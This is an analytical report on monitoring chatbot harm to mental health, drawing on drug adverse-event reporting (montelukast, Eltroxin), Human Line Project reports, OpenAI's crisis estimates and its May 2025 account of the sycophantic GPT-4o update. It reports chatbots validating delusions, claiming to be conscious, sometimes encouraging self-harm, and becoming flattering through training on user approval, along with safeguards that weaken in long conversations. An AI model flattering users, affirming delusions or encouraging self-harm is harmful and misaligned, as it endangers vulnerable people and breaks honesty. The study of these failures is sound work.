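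Underreporting is hard to correct for because the studies varied widely and nobody knows whether a given drug is typical. Thirty reports would represent 500 events only if 94 percent of cases were missing. Underreporting affects the PRR less. If people reported one in 20 of every kind of event for every drug, all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same factor and the ratio would stay the same. But the PRR is distorted when people report one event more readily than another.

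Publicity has that effect. The international guideline calls the result "stimulated reporting" and lists litigation and media coverage among its causes. FDA training slides also list media attention as a factor in reporting. If a news story prompted 30 more people to report nightmares in the invented example, the PRR would rise from 3.75 to 6.5 with no increase in actual nightmares. Regulators still accept these reports, because a person who learns from the news that a drug can cause nightmares may be right that it caused theirs.

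In New Zealand, reports of side effects from the thyroid drug Eltroxin rose sharply after its maker changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance in 2007, but not the active ingredient. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) found that the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in about 30 years, then more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. In later work, Faasse and colleagues found that after television coverage, people became more likely to report the symptoms it had mentioned. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but that could hardly explain why reports of those symptoms increased after the broadcasts.

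### Montelukast

Montelukast, an asthma and hay fever drug that Merck sells as Singulair, shows how this process works with a psychiatric harm. The FDA approved it in 1998. By early 2008 Merck had added depression and suicidal behaviour to the side effects on the label, and that March the FDA announced a review of the possible link with suicide.

In placebo-controlled trials of montelukast, one of the 9,929 patients who took the drug had suicidal thoughts and none died by suicide. These results gave little support to the concern, but the trials were not designed to look for psychiatric effects, and one case among that many patients is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 1,800. In 2009 the FDA asked for a precaution on the label about neuropsychiatric events, including agitation, nightmares, depression and suicidal thinking.

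Reports kept arriving, and larger studies disagreed with each other. *Montelukast and Neuropsychiatric Events in Children with Asthma* (Glockler-Lauf et al., 2019) found that Ontario children with a new psychiatric event had nearly twice the odds of having been prescribed montelukast. *Risk of Psychiatric Adverse Events Among Montelukast Users* (Sansing-Foster et al., 2021) used the FDA's network of insurance records to compare more than 450,000 users with similar patients on inhaled steroids. It found no significant increase in self-harm or in hospital treatment for depression. Neither result is decisive. Children with worse asthma may be more anxious and also more likely to get montelukast, which would make the drug look more dangerous than it is. Insurance records also miss children who stop the tablets because of nightmares and never see a psychiatrist, so a study based on them would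 undercount the harm.

On 4 March 2020 the FDA nevertheless required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and advised doctors not to prescribe montelukast for mild hay fever when other treatments would do. It had found 82 reports of suicide among users up to May 2019. The FDA could not tell from that number whether the drug was causing suicides, because more than nine million Americans took it in 2018 alone. Some of them would have died by suicide without it, and most such deaths would probably never have been reported.

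The FDA issued its warning about montelukast twelve years after announcing its review, without claiming to have settled whether the drug causes psychiatric side effects. It reasoned that relieving a runny nose did not justify a possible risk of suicide, and that many doctors and patients did not know about the existing precaution. The dispute continued after the warning. In 2024, FDA scientists reported laboratory evidence that montelukast binds to several receptors found in the brain, which makes an effect on mood more plausible but does not show that it occurs in patients.

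A regulator that insisted on proof might still be waiting for it. The FDA could act while the harm was uncertain because the drug's benefit was modest and patients had alternatives. Weighing harm against benefit is harder for a chatbot with hundreds of uses, since a warning that makes sense for someone who is becoming paranoid may be irrelevant to someone writing a spreadsheet formula.

### Why most chatbots fall outside the system

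No drug rule covers chatbots, so the FDA could apply its reporting requirements only by treating the software as a medical device. US law defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains how the FDA's 2026 guidance separates devices from "general wellness" products, which must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, and companion apps offer company, so neither makes the claims about diagnosis or treatment that would most clearly bring it under the device rules.

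Many users ignore the distinction. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) draws on the group's own research to argue that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their makers call them, and that many developers choose words like "companionship" to stay outside the rules. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that OpenAI cannot take ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, out of the FDA's reach merely with a disclaimer that the product does not diagnose. That argument is stronger for a product with "Health" in its name than for ordinary ChatGPT.

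On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health chatbots. The meeting concerned medical devices, and the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that it would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA had not yet authorised any medical device that used generative AI for mental health.

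FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults who are not seeing a therapist. Members thought it could widen access to care, but worried that it would miss signs of danger, change its behaviour after updates or encourage overuse. They wanted the maker to watch for all these problems after approval and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that members were more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They saw much greater risks in a version that diagnosed people without a clinician, or one for children.

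Several members of the public tried to bring the discussion back to the chatbots people already use. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study language models, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions. Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules were adequate for low-risk products. Two MIT speakers, Celi and Hilel, questioned whether conventional monitoring could work for software that changes constantly, and asked for independent researchers to have access for testing. Regulators can pool reports on a drug across years because its chemistry stays the same, whereas reports on one chatbot may describe a dozen different models.

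The committee only advises the FDA, and its discussion created no duty for developers. If the agency followed the advice, a company whose prescription chatbot has a few thousand patients would have to collect reports of harm, while the developer of a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would not.

Woebot Health, a chatbot company, built a system of this kind. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes it in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. The company had a safety committee chaired by an outside doctor, a head of "device vigilance" and a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious events. Staff collected complaints, surveyed users and reviewed transcripts that software had flagged for worrying language. Darcy reports that the company detected no serious adverse events among the more than 1.5 million people who used Woebot.

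That record is less reassuring than it sounds. At the US suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, around 17 of 1.5 million people would die by suicide in a month, whatever software they used. A system that recorded every adverse event, whether or not the product seemed to cause it, should have found some. Woebot may have counted only events that looked related to the product, or it may not have heard about the rest. Even so, Darcy found the monitoring so slow and expensive that other companies could be tempted to behave as if they were not regulated.

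## Measuring chatbot harm from user reports and company data

No regulator runs a Yellow Card scheme for chatbots. The nearest equivalent is a web form run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people who believe a chatbot damaged their mental health, and for their families. Psychiatrists have analysed reports submitted through the form, and OpenAI has published estimates based on its users' conversations. The reports describe serious harm but don't show how common it is. OpenAI's figures, which cover hundreds of millions of people, can't fill that gap because they don't show whether ChatGPT harmed any of them.

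### The Human Line Project reports

The group collected reports between August 2025 and February 2026, removed identifying details and passed 237 of them to King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, analyzes the 185 reports left after removing duplicates and those with too little detail. Of these, 95 were first-hand accounts and 90 came from relatives, partners, friends and others. The median age was 35, and 126 of the reports involved ChatGPT.

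Two raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that delusional beliefs were clearly present in 102 reports (55 percent). Of those, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 involved beliefs about persecution. The most common theme, which appeared in 47, was that the AI was conscious. Fifty of the 102 reports described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs.

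Of the 185 reports, 105 mentioned isolation, 61 a relationship breaking down, 39 a hospital admission and 31 a lost job. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

The raters could count a chatbot as validating a delusion only when somebody mentioned it, and the form for relatives had no question about it. The other 52 reports therefore include some from people who never saw the conversation or didn't think to describe it, so the reports don't show that chatbots validate delusions about half the time.

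The forms affected other results too. Relatives had to answer a direct question about isolation, and 84 percent of their reports mentioned it, compared with 31 percent of first-hand reports. Relatives were not asked about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, and only 9 percent of their reports mentioned one, compared with more than half of first-hand reports. The combined figure of 32 percent is therefore almost certainly too low.

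Before the third rater stepped in, the first two agreed about delusions in 70.8 percent of reports. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies chance agreement of about 39 percent:

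(0.708 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52

That is moderate agreement, so other clinicians might have counted noticeably more or fewer than 102. The raters agreed every time about deaths by suicide, but they agreed much less (kappa 0.35) on whether a report described someone's first mental illness. The 83 reports coded as first illnesses are therefore weak support for the state attorneys general's claim that chatbots have harmed people with no earlier vulnerability.

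Everyone in the sample had sought out a place to report harm, and nobody checked their accounts against medical records. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection", which is a fair description. The founder of the Human Line Project is a co-author, and two of the King's researchers have received OpenAI funding for other work.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Only 86 reports gave the month and year the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, so the timing fits the idea that the update caused a surge in delusions.

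The update fits the cluster only loosely, though. It was in use for only days before OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, whereas the cluster lasts two quarters. Allan Brooks's conversation about pi began in May. The Observer's investigation, republished in Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), describes Jim, an Englishman who was detained in a psychiatric hospital that April and had been talking to Grok, another company's chatbot. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic, so the model could have caused many of the cases even if the update did not.

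Morrin and colleagues mention two other explanations, growing chatbot use and ChatGPT's new ability, added in April 2025, to draw on a user's past conversations. The survey's timing probably contributed too. It opened in August 2025, when a crisis from that spring was still fresh. Someone who fell ill in 2023 was less likely to come across the form, and someone who fell ill in January 2026 had only weeks to fill it in. Reports would therefore have bunched somewhat in the middle even if the rate of harm had been constant.

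A better test would compare new cases across chatbots. If cases among ChatGPT users jumped in late April and dropped after the rollback, while cases among Grok and Gemini users did not, the update would be a likely cause. Eighty-six reports, dated only to the nearest month, are too few and too imprecise for this comparison.

OpenAI's records might have settled the question, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI therefore had no earlier figures to compare with.

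### What complete chat logs add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analyzed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The OECD's monitor counts this study as one incident. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the same people may appear in both studies.

The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had a language model apply them to every message. They checked 560 of its decisions by hand. The model matched the human majority 77.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the level of agreement among the humans.

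The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 percent. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since users who are already absorbed may be more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking.

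In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. Such a claim appears in only 28 of the 95 first-hand Human Line reports. The gap suggests that short written accounts leave out a lot of what the chatbot did, although the two groups differ because the Stanford team kept only logs with evidence of delusions.

The logs still had an important hole. The researchers could not work out which model nine of the participants had used.

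### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis or dependence. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
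| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, which also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added to get a total of nearly three million people. The weekly figures can't be added over a year either, because the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning might be largely the same people every week or mostly new ones.

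OpenAI's staff wrote guides describing each kind of sensitive conversation and had outside clinicians review the guides. A detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to match the descriptions. The company warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them can greatly change the totals. It also warned that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

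An invented example shows how much false alarms could matter. Suppose 160,000 of the 800 million users (0.02 percent) really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90 percent of them, or 144,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the other users, or about 400,000 people, it flags 544,000 in total. That is roughly 0.07 percent of users, and almost three-quarters of those flagged are false alarms.

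OpenAI may have corrected for this, but outsiders cannot tell. Even members of its expert council on wellbeing do not know how the company arrived at the psychosis figure, according to the Pulitzer Center article. One member, speaking anonymously, called parts of the process "opaque".

Moore and colleagues read every message that their software had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of 81. For thoughts of violence, they confirmed only 82 of 133, even though these logs came from people in obvious trouble, where real cases should be easier to find than in ordinary traffic. They also point out that people use euphemisms for suicide, which software may miss, so OpenAI's figure could be too low or too high.

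In October 2025, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* praised OpenAI for publishing the estimates and hoped for an update within six months to a year. None seems to have appeared. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis. A later OpenAI post reported that its GPT-5.5 Instant model handled suicide and self-harm better, but this measured the model's replies, not the number of people affected. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still quoted the figure from autumn 2025. OpenAI told the Observer that its estimates may change significantly as it learns more.

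### Distress is not the same as harm

Some of the 560,000 people would have been ill without ChatGPT, though news coverage often treats the whole group as its victims. Serious thoughts of suicide, for example, are common among young adults, and Platformer cites a figure of 12.6 percent for Americans aged 18 to 25 in 2024.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. In some conversations the chatbot may have helped. The 1.2 million includes any suicidal user whom ChatGPT persuades to call a friend, as well as any whom it encourages to die.

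Telling those two users apart would require OpenAI to publish how often ChatGPT replies badly in real conversations. It has published only how much that rate has changed. It estimated that, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, poor replies in recent traffic had fallen by 65 percent for psychosis and for suicide, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. A 65 percent fall could be from 10 percent of replies to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. Even a published rate would depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a poor reply, and the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

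Medical records come closer to measuring harm, because a clinician has examined the patient. According to PsyPost, researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. Moore and colleagues report that 38 of the patients, about 0.07 percent, indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The match with OpenAI's psychosis figure is a coincidence, since OpenAI's figure is a share of all ChatGPT users in a week and the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over nearly three years.

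The count of 38 is probably too low, because doctors who never ask about chatbots have nothing to record about them. Jim's doctors took months to make the connection. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Neuroscience News that part of the rise in such notes over time was probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a similar search at a large US medical centre linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of patients. Of those cases, 61 percent were first episodes of psychosis. First-episode patients may be especially vulnerable, or they may use chatbots more than people who have been ill for decades.

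### Separating harm from exposure

If reports of harm double in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be using them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately, then comparing how fast each is growing.

They first define exactly what to count. In their main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not the user came to any harm afterwards.

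The researchers first searched the two main incident databases, then made their own estimates for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Cases of harm those entries represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
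| Estimated harm (conversations with a bad reply) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated exposure (all relevant conversations) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harm divided by exposure | 60% | 33% |

The database counts are useless as a trend. The broad entries on OpenAI's estimate and on thousands of chatbot personas account for nearly all of the jump from two cases to at least 10,014. The OECD's 77 entries shrink to three cases. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a minimum, and built the larger estimates in three steps:

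1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, the share in the United States (about 18 percent) and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. From these they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15 percent of those users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent.
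3. They assumed that the chatbot replies badly in 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They based these shares on OpenAI's test results.

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by about 3, so the rate of harm fell. The framework has four categories for trends in exposure and the rate of harm. "Escalating" means the rate rises while exposure grows or holds steady, and "Mitigating" means the rate falls or holds steady while exposure grows. "Concentrating" and "Receding" apply when exposure shrinks. Cases too uncertain to categorize are labeled "Unclassifiable".

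The researchers classified the self-harm case as Mitigating, with medium confidence. To test this, they redrew the estimates many times, allowing each harm figure to be off by a factor of about two and each exposure figure by a factor of about 1.5. The result was Mitigating in 58.6 percent of the draws, Unclassifiable in 31.6 percent and Escalating in 9.8 percent. The estimated number of bad conversations still rose by 1.6 million, so a Mitigating label is not necessarily good news.

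The figure of four million is probably far too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to every relevant conversation. They argue that a constant bias cancels out when years are compared, but this holds only if ordinary conversations improved in proportion to the hard ones.

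There is some reason to doubt the drop from 60 to 8 percent, which is a reduction of 87 percent. Clinicians who compared answers from GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5 on difficult self-harm conversations found 52 percent fewer bad answers from GPT-5. A reduction of that size would have left the rate at about 29 percent.

The other inputs also determine much of the result. All the growth in exposure comes from growth in chatbot users, because the 0.15 percent never changes. The 60 percent applies to every month from January 2024 to July 2025, so the estimate doesn't reflect any effect of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and recovery within one year.

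The "Mitigating" verdict is therefore mostly a restatement of OpenAI's own test results. The calculation would be much more convincing if chatbot companies published the actual share of bad replies each month. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of harm is too private and diffuse for incident reports to capture, and that measuring it requires surveys and company data instead.

### A report form for chatbot harm

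Better reports would still help, because company data show what happened in the chat and rarely what happened to the person afterwards. The Human Line Project's form for relatives asks about the platform, the type of harm, changes in behaviour and when it happened. It has no field for the model version, the memory setting or a transcript. A form designed for investigation could keep the drug regulators' low bar for a valid report and add these fields:

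| Field | What it would record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version on each date, which the developer fills in | Links cases to a particular update |
| Memory setting | Whether memory was on, and what the chatbot had stored | Explains replies that the visible chat does not |
| Length of use | Months of use, hours a day and the longest conversation | Separates sudden harm from slow harm |
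| Outcome | Hospital admission, suicide attempt, lost job, recovery, and what happened after the person stopped | Shows how serious the case was |
| Other explanations | Earlier illness, drugs, lost sleep and recent treatment | Helps an assessor judge the chatbot's part |
| Transcript | The full conversation, if the user consents | Shows what the chatbot actually wrote |

Everyone should get the same questions about outcomes. Otherwise, relatives' reports will again look worse than users' own just because the forms differ. Every question should allow "don't know" as an answer.

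Incident reports should record length of use in more detail than a tick box allows. Among the 64 Human Line reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Research by OpenAI and MIT had troubling findings about heavy users as early as March 2025, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an extract from the New York Times investigation. Some OpenAI employees thought that study was too small and poorly designed. Recording length of use in a standard field across thousands of reports would be one way to find out whether they were right.

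Consent is difficult because a person in the middle of a delusion may hand over a transcript believing it proves a great discovery, then regret it after recovering. The form could let users send the basic facts at once, ask them again about the transcript a few weeks later, and allow them to withdraw it.

### Compared with a drug report

An investigator with a transcript knows far more about a chatbot's role in a case than a drug assessor usually knows about a drug's role. The mother in Leeds can report that her son had nightmares after taking montelukast, but there is no record of what the drug did in his brain. A transcript shows each of the chatbot's replies and whether the chatbot or the user introduced the strange idea.

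Researchers can also repeat a case hundreds of times with a simulated user, which avoids the danger of a drug rechallenge. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) varied the user's age, sex, income and circumstances in 18 reported cases, including psychosis, suicide and addiction, to produce 2,160 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario on four models. A fifth model judged that 37 percent of the replies it graded made further harm more likely.

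That percentage depends on a judge that was given each reply without the earlier conversation, which is a serious weakness when the danger builds gradually. The method is more useful for comparing models. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, ran an increasingly delusional conversation on five of them. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation went on, according to the Pulitzer Center article. A rerun like this can show that a model has a flaw, but not that the flaw made a particular person ill.

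Rerunning a conversation also requires access to the model that produced it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so anyone who wants to rerun a 2025 GPT-4o conversation depends on the company to make a copy of the model available.

The biggest disadvantage of user reports is that they don't show how many people were exposed, so report counts can be misleading. If a developer receives 30 reports of delusions from people with memory turned on and ten from people with it off, memory looks dangerous. But if a million people had it on and only 100,000 had it off, the rates are 30 and 100 per million, and memory looks protective. Drug regulators can use prescriptions to estimate how many people took a medicine, but only the developer knows how many people used each version of a chatbot with each setting. Regulators' reporting ratio doesn't require exposure figures, but it requires a large pool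 of reports on other products, and two-thirds of the Human Line reports are about ChatGPT.

Developers could supply much of the missing information. Moore and colleagues call on them to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They want the data to include borderline cases, where the pattern of use was worrying but nobody reported harm.

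Borderline cases matter because all 19 users in their study had become delusional. The chatbot that told them their ideas were momentous may have said much the same to millions of people who dismissed it. Researchers need data on both groups to find out what distinguishes them. They might learn that the flattery matters less than the hours of use or the lack of sleep, in which case developers would need a different fix.

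OpenAI already has tools that could find such cases. It has described AI judges that review millions of conversations, quote the evidence of a problem and estimate its effect on the user. People would have to check a sample of the results, given how often Moore's software was wrong, and OpenAI may have too few staff to do so. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

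Privacy is the strongest argument against sharing chat logs. Removing the names from a year of someone's most intimate conversations does not make them anonymous, since a former partner could still recognise the story. Moore and colleagues decided not to release their logs in full for this reason. Approved researchers could instead analyse the conversations in a secure repository and take away only the totals. The developer could also publish exposure by model version and memory setting without sharing any messages.

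## Explaining failures and notifying affected users

User reports and company statistics can suggest that a chatbot is harming people, but someone then has to explain the failure and warn those affected. Software companies explain serious failures in post-mortems, and when personal data leaks, they also write to the people affected. OpenAI has published something close to a post-mortem of a sycophantic model. Notifying the model's users would have been harder, because some of them may have been delusional or suicidal when they received the message.

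### What goes into a post-mortem

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, says that the company's engineers write a post-mortem after any significant failure. Each team agrees in advance which events require one, typically an outage that users notice, any loss of data, an emergency rollback to the previous version, or a problem that the monitoring software missed. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it widely inside the company, leaving out anything that could identify a user.

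These post-mortems are "blameless", meaning the writers look for causes in the system and assume that everyone involved acted in good faith. The practice began in healthcare and aviation, and it is meant to stop engineers from hiding mistakes because they expect punishment. Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately, explained it at a company meeting, and received two bonuses from colleagues and applause. Blamelessness protects employees from shaming, but it doesn't determine what the company owes the people it has harmed.

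Google's workbook chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, compares a bad and a good post-mortem of the same accident, in which maintenance software wiped the disks of servers around the world. The bad one gave no figure except the duration, proposed making people less error-prone, and took four months to publish. The good one was published within a week. It included measurements of the damage, and every follow-up action had an owner, a priority and a checkable result. When a similar accident happened three years later, the earlier fixes greatly reduced the damage.

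Google wants post-mortems to include an estimate of the impact even when exact data is missing. In its sample, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces in a slide presentation, an imaginary search service fails for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries.

A chatbot can reinforce a delusion without setting off any of Google's usual triggers for a post-mortem, because the service stays online and no data disappears. A chatbot developer would need to add triggers such as a death, a hospital admission or a sudden rise in complaints about one model version. Google also lets anyone with a stake in an event request a post-mortem. At a chatbot company, that could include the user or the user's family.

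### The GPT-4o account of May 2025

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and, by OpenAI's own description, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first posted a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a much fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The fuller account has most of the parts that Google's engineers would expect.

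| Usual part | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Release on 24 and 25 April, a change to the model's standing instructions late on the 27th, and a rollback that began on the 28th and took about 24 hours |
| Cause | Several training changes that together made the model too agreeable |
| Why nobody stopped it | Good test results outweighed some testers' unease, and no launch test measured sycophancy |
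| Impact | The kinds of bad reply, but no number of people affected and nothing about injuries |
| Follow-up | Six changes to the release process, without owners, deadlines or measurable results |

The most useful part explains the cause. OpenAI adjusts its models by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

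Changing how much each training signal counts can make a model more flattering. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

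OpenAI called its explanation of the sycophancy an "early assessment". Besides using thumbs-up data, it had changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. It didn't publish the weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

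OpenAI was also frank about why it released the update. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not specifically cover it. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

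Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of an outage. The comparison is fair as far as the engineering goes, because OpenAI published the explanation within days of the rollback, blamed no individual employee and admitted a bad decision that it could have left out.

The missing impact figures are a serious gap, though. In its first post, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it didn't say how many of them had talked to the updated model. It could also have sampled conversations with that model to estimate how often it validated something dangerous.

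OpenAI later estimated, in October, that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was the same in the week of the update, about 350,000 such people were using ChatGPT then. Most of them may have come to no harm from the update, and some may not have used GPT-4o at all. But an engineer with even a rough estimate of their number would have had good reason to look for injuries before treating the matter as closed.

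### Whether OpenAI made the changes it promised

The six promises were to let behavioural problems block a launch, add an optional early testing phase, take testers' impressions more seriously, improve the tests, measure how well models follow OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour, and announce even small updates. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It doesn't seem to have publicly reviewed this list, so outsiders have to work out from later announcements whether it kept its promises.

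OpenAI has clearly done more testing. In October 2025 it published test results for an updated GPT-5 and the August version, some of them from new sets of test conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional dependence, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also explained what it had changed and why, so in at least this case it kept its promise to communicate better.

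The 50 percent score raises doubts about OpenAI's promise that problems with a model's behaviour could stop a release. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August, three months after making that promise, and described it as a meaningful improvement on emotional reliance. That could still be true if GPT-4o was even worse on these deliberately difficult conversations. The company may not have had this test in August, but it doesn't appear to have published a minimum score for release.

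The remaining promises are almost impossible for outsiders to check. Only OpenAI knows whether testers' unease has since delayed a launch. Google's rule that each action needs a checkable result would have helped. For example, OpenAI could have promised to publish a sycophancy score with every update and to withhold any model that scored worse than the one it replaced.

### The admission about long conversations

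On 26 August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* disclosed a more general flaw. ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, and parts of its safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. A user who mentions suicide might at first get a crisis referral but, many messages later, get an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI described two other weaknesses. Software that screens replies had sometimes underestimated how serious the content was and failed to block it. ChatGPT could also miss danger unrelated to self-harm. In OpenAI's example, someone who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. The chatbot might treat this as play, ask curious questions and subtly reinforce the belief.

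This was a valuable warning that families could act on. It was much less useful to researchers, because OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation had to be before the danger began, how often the safeguards failed, which models were affected, or when its staff had discovered the problem.

OpenAI followed up on this flaw. A week later, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan that included parental controls and sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they answer. In October, according to The Decoder, the company said the updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations. In 2026 OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which give the model safety context that a single message may not reveal. The 95 percent figure is encouraging, but OpenAI had published no comparable figure in August, so it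 doesn't show how much the safeguards improved.

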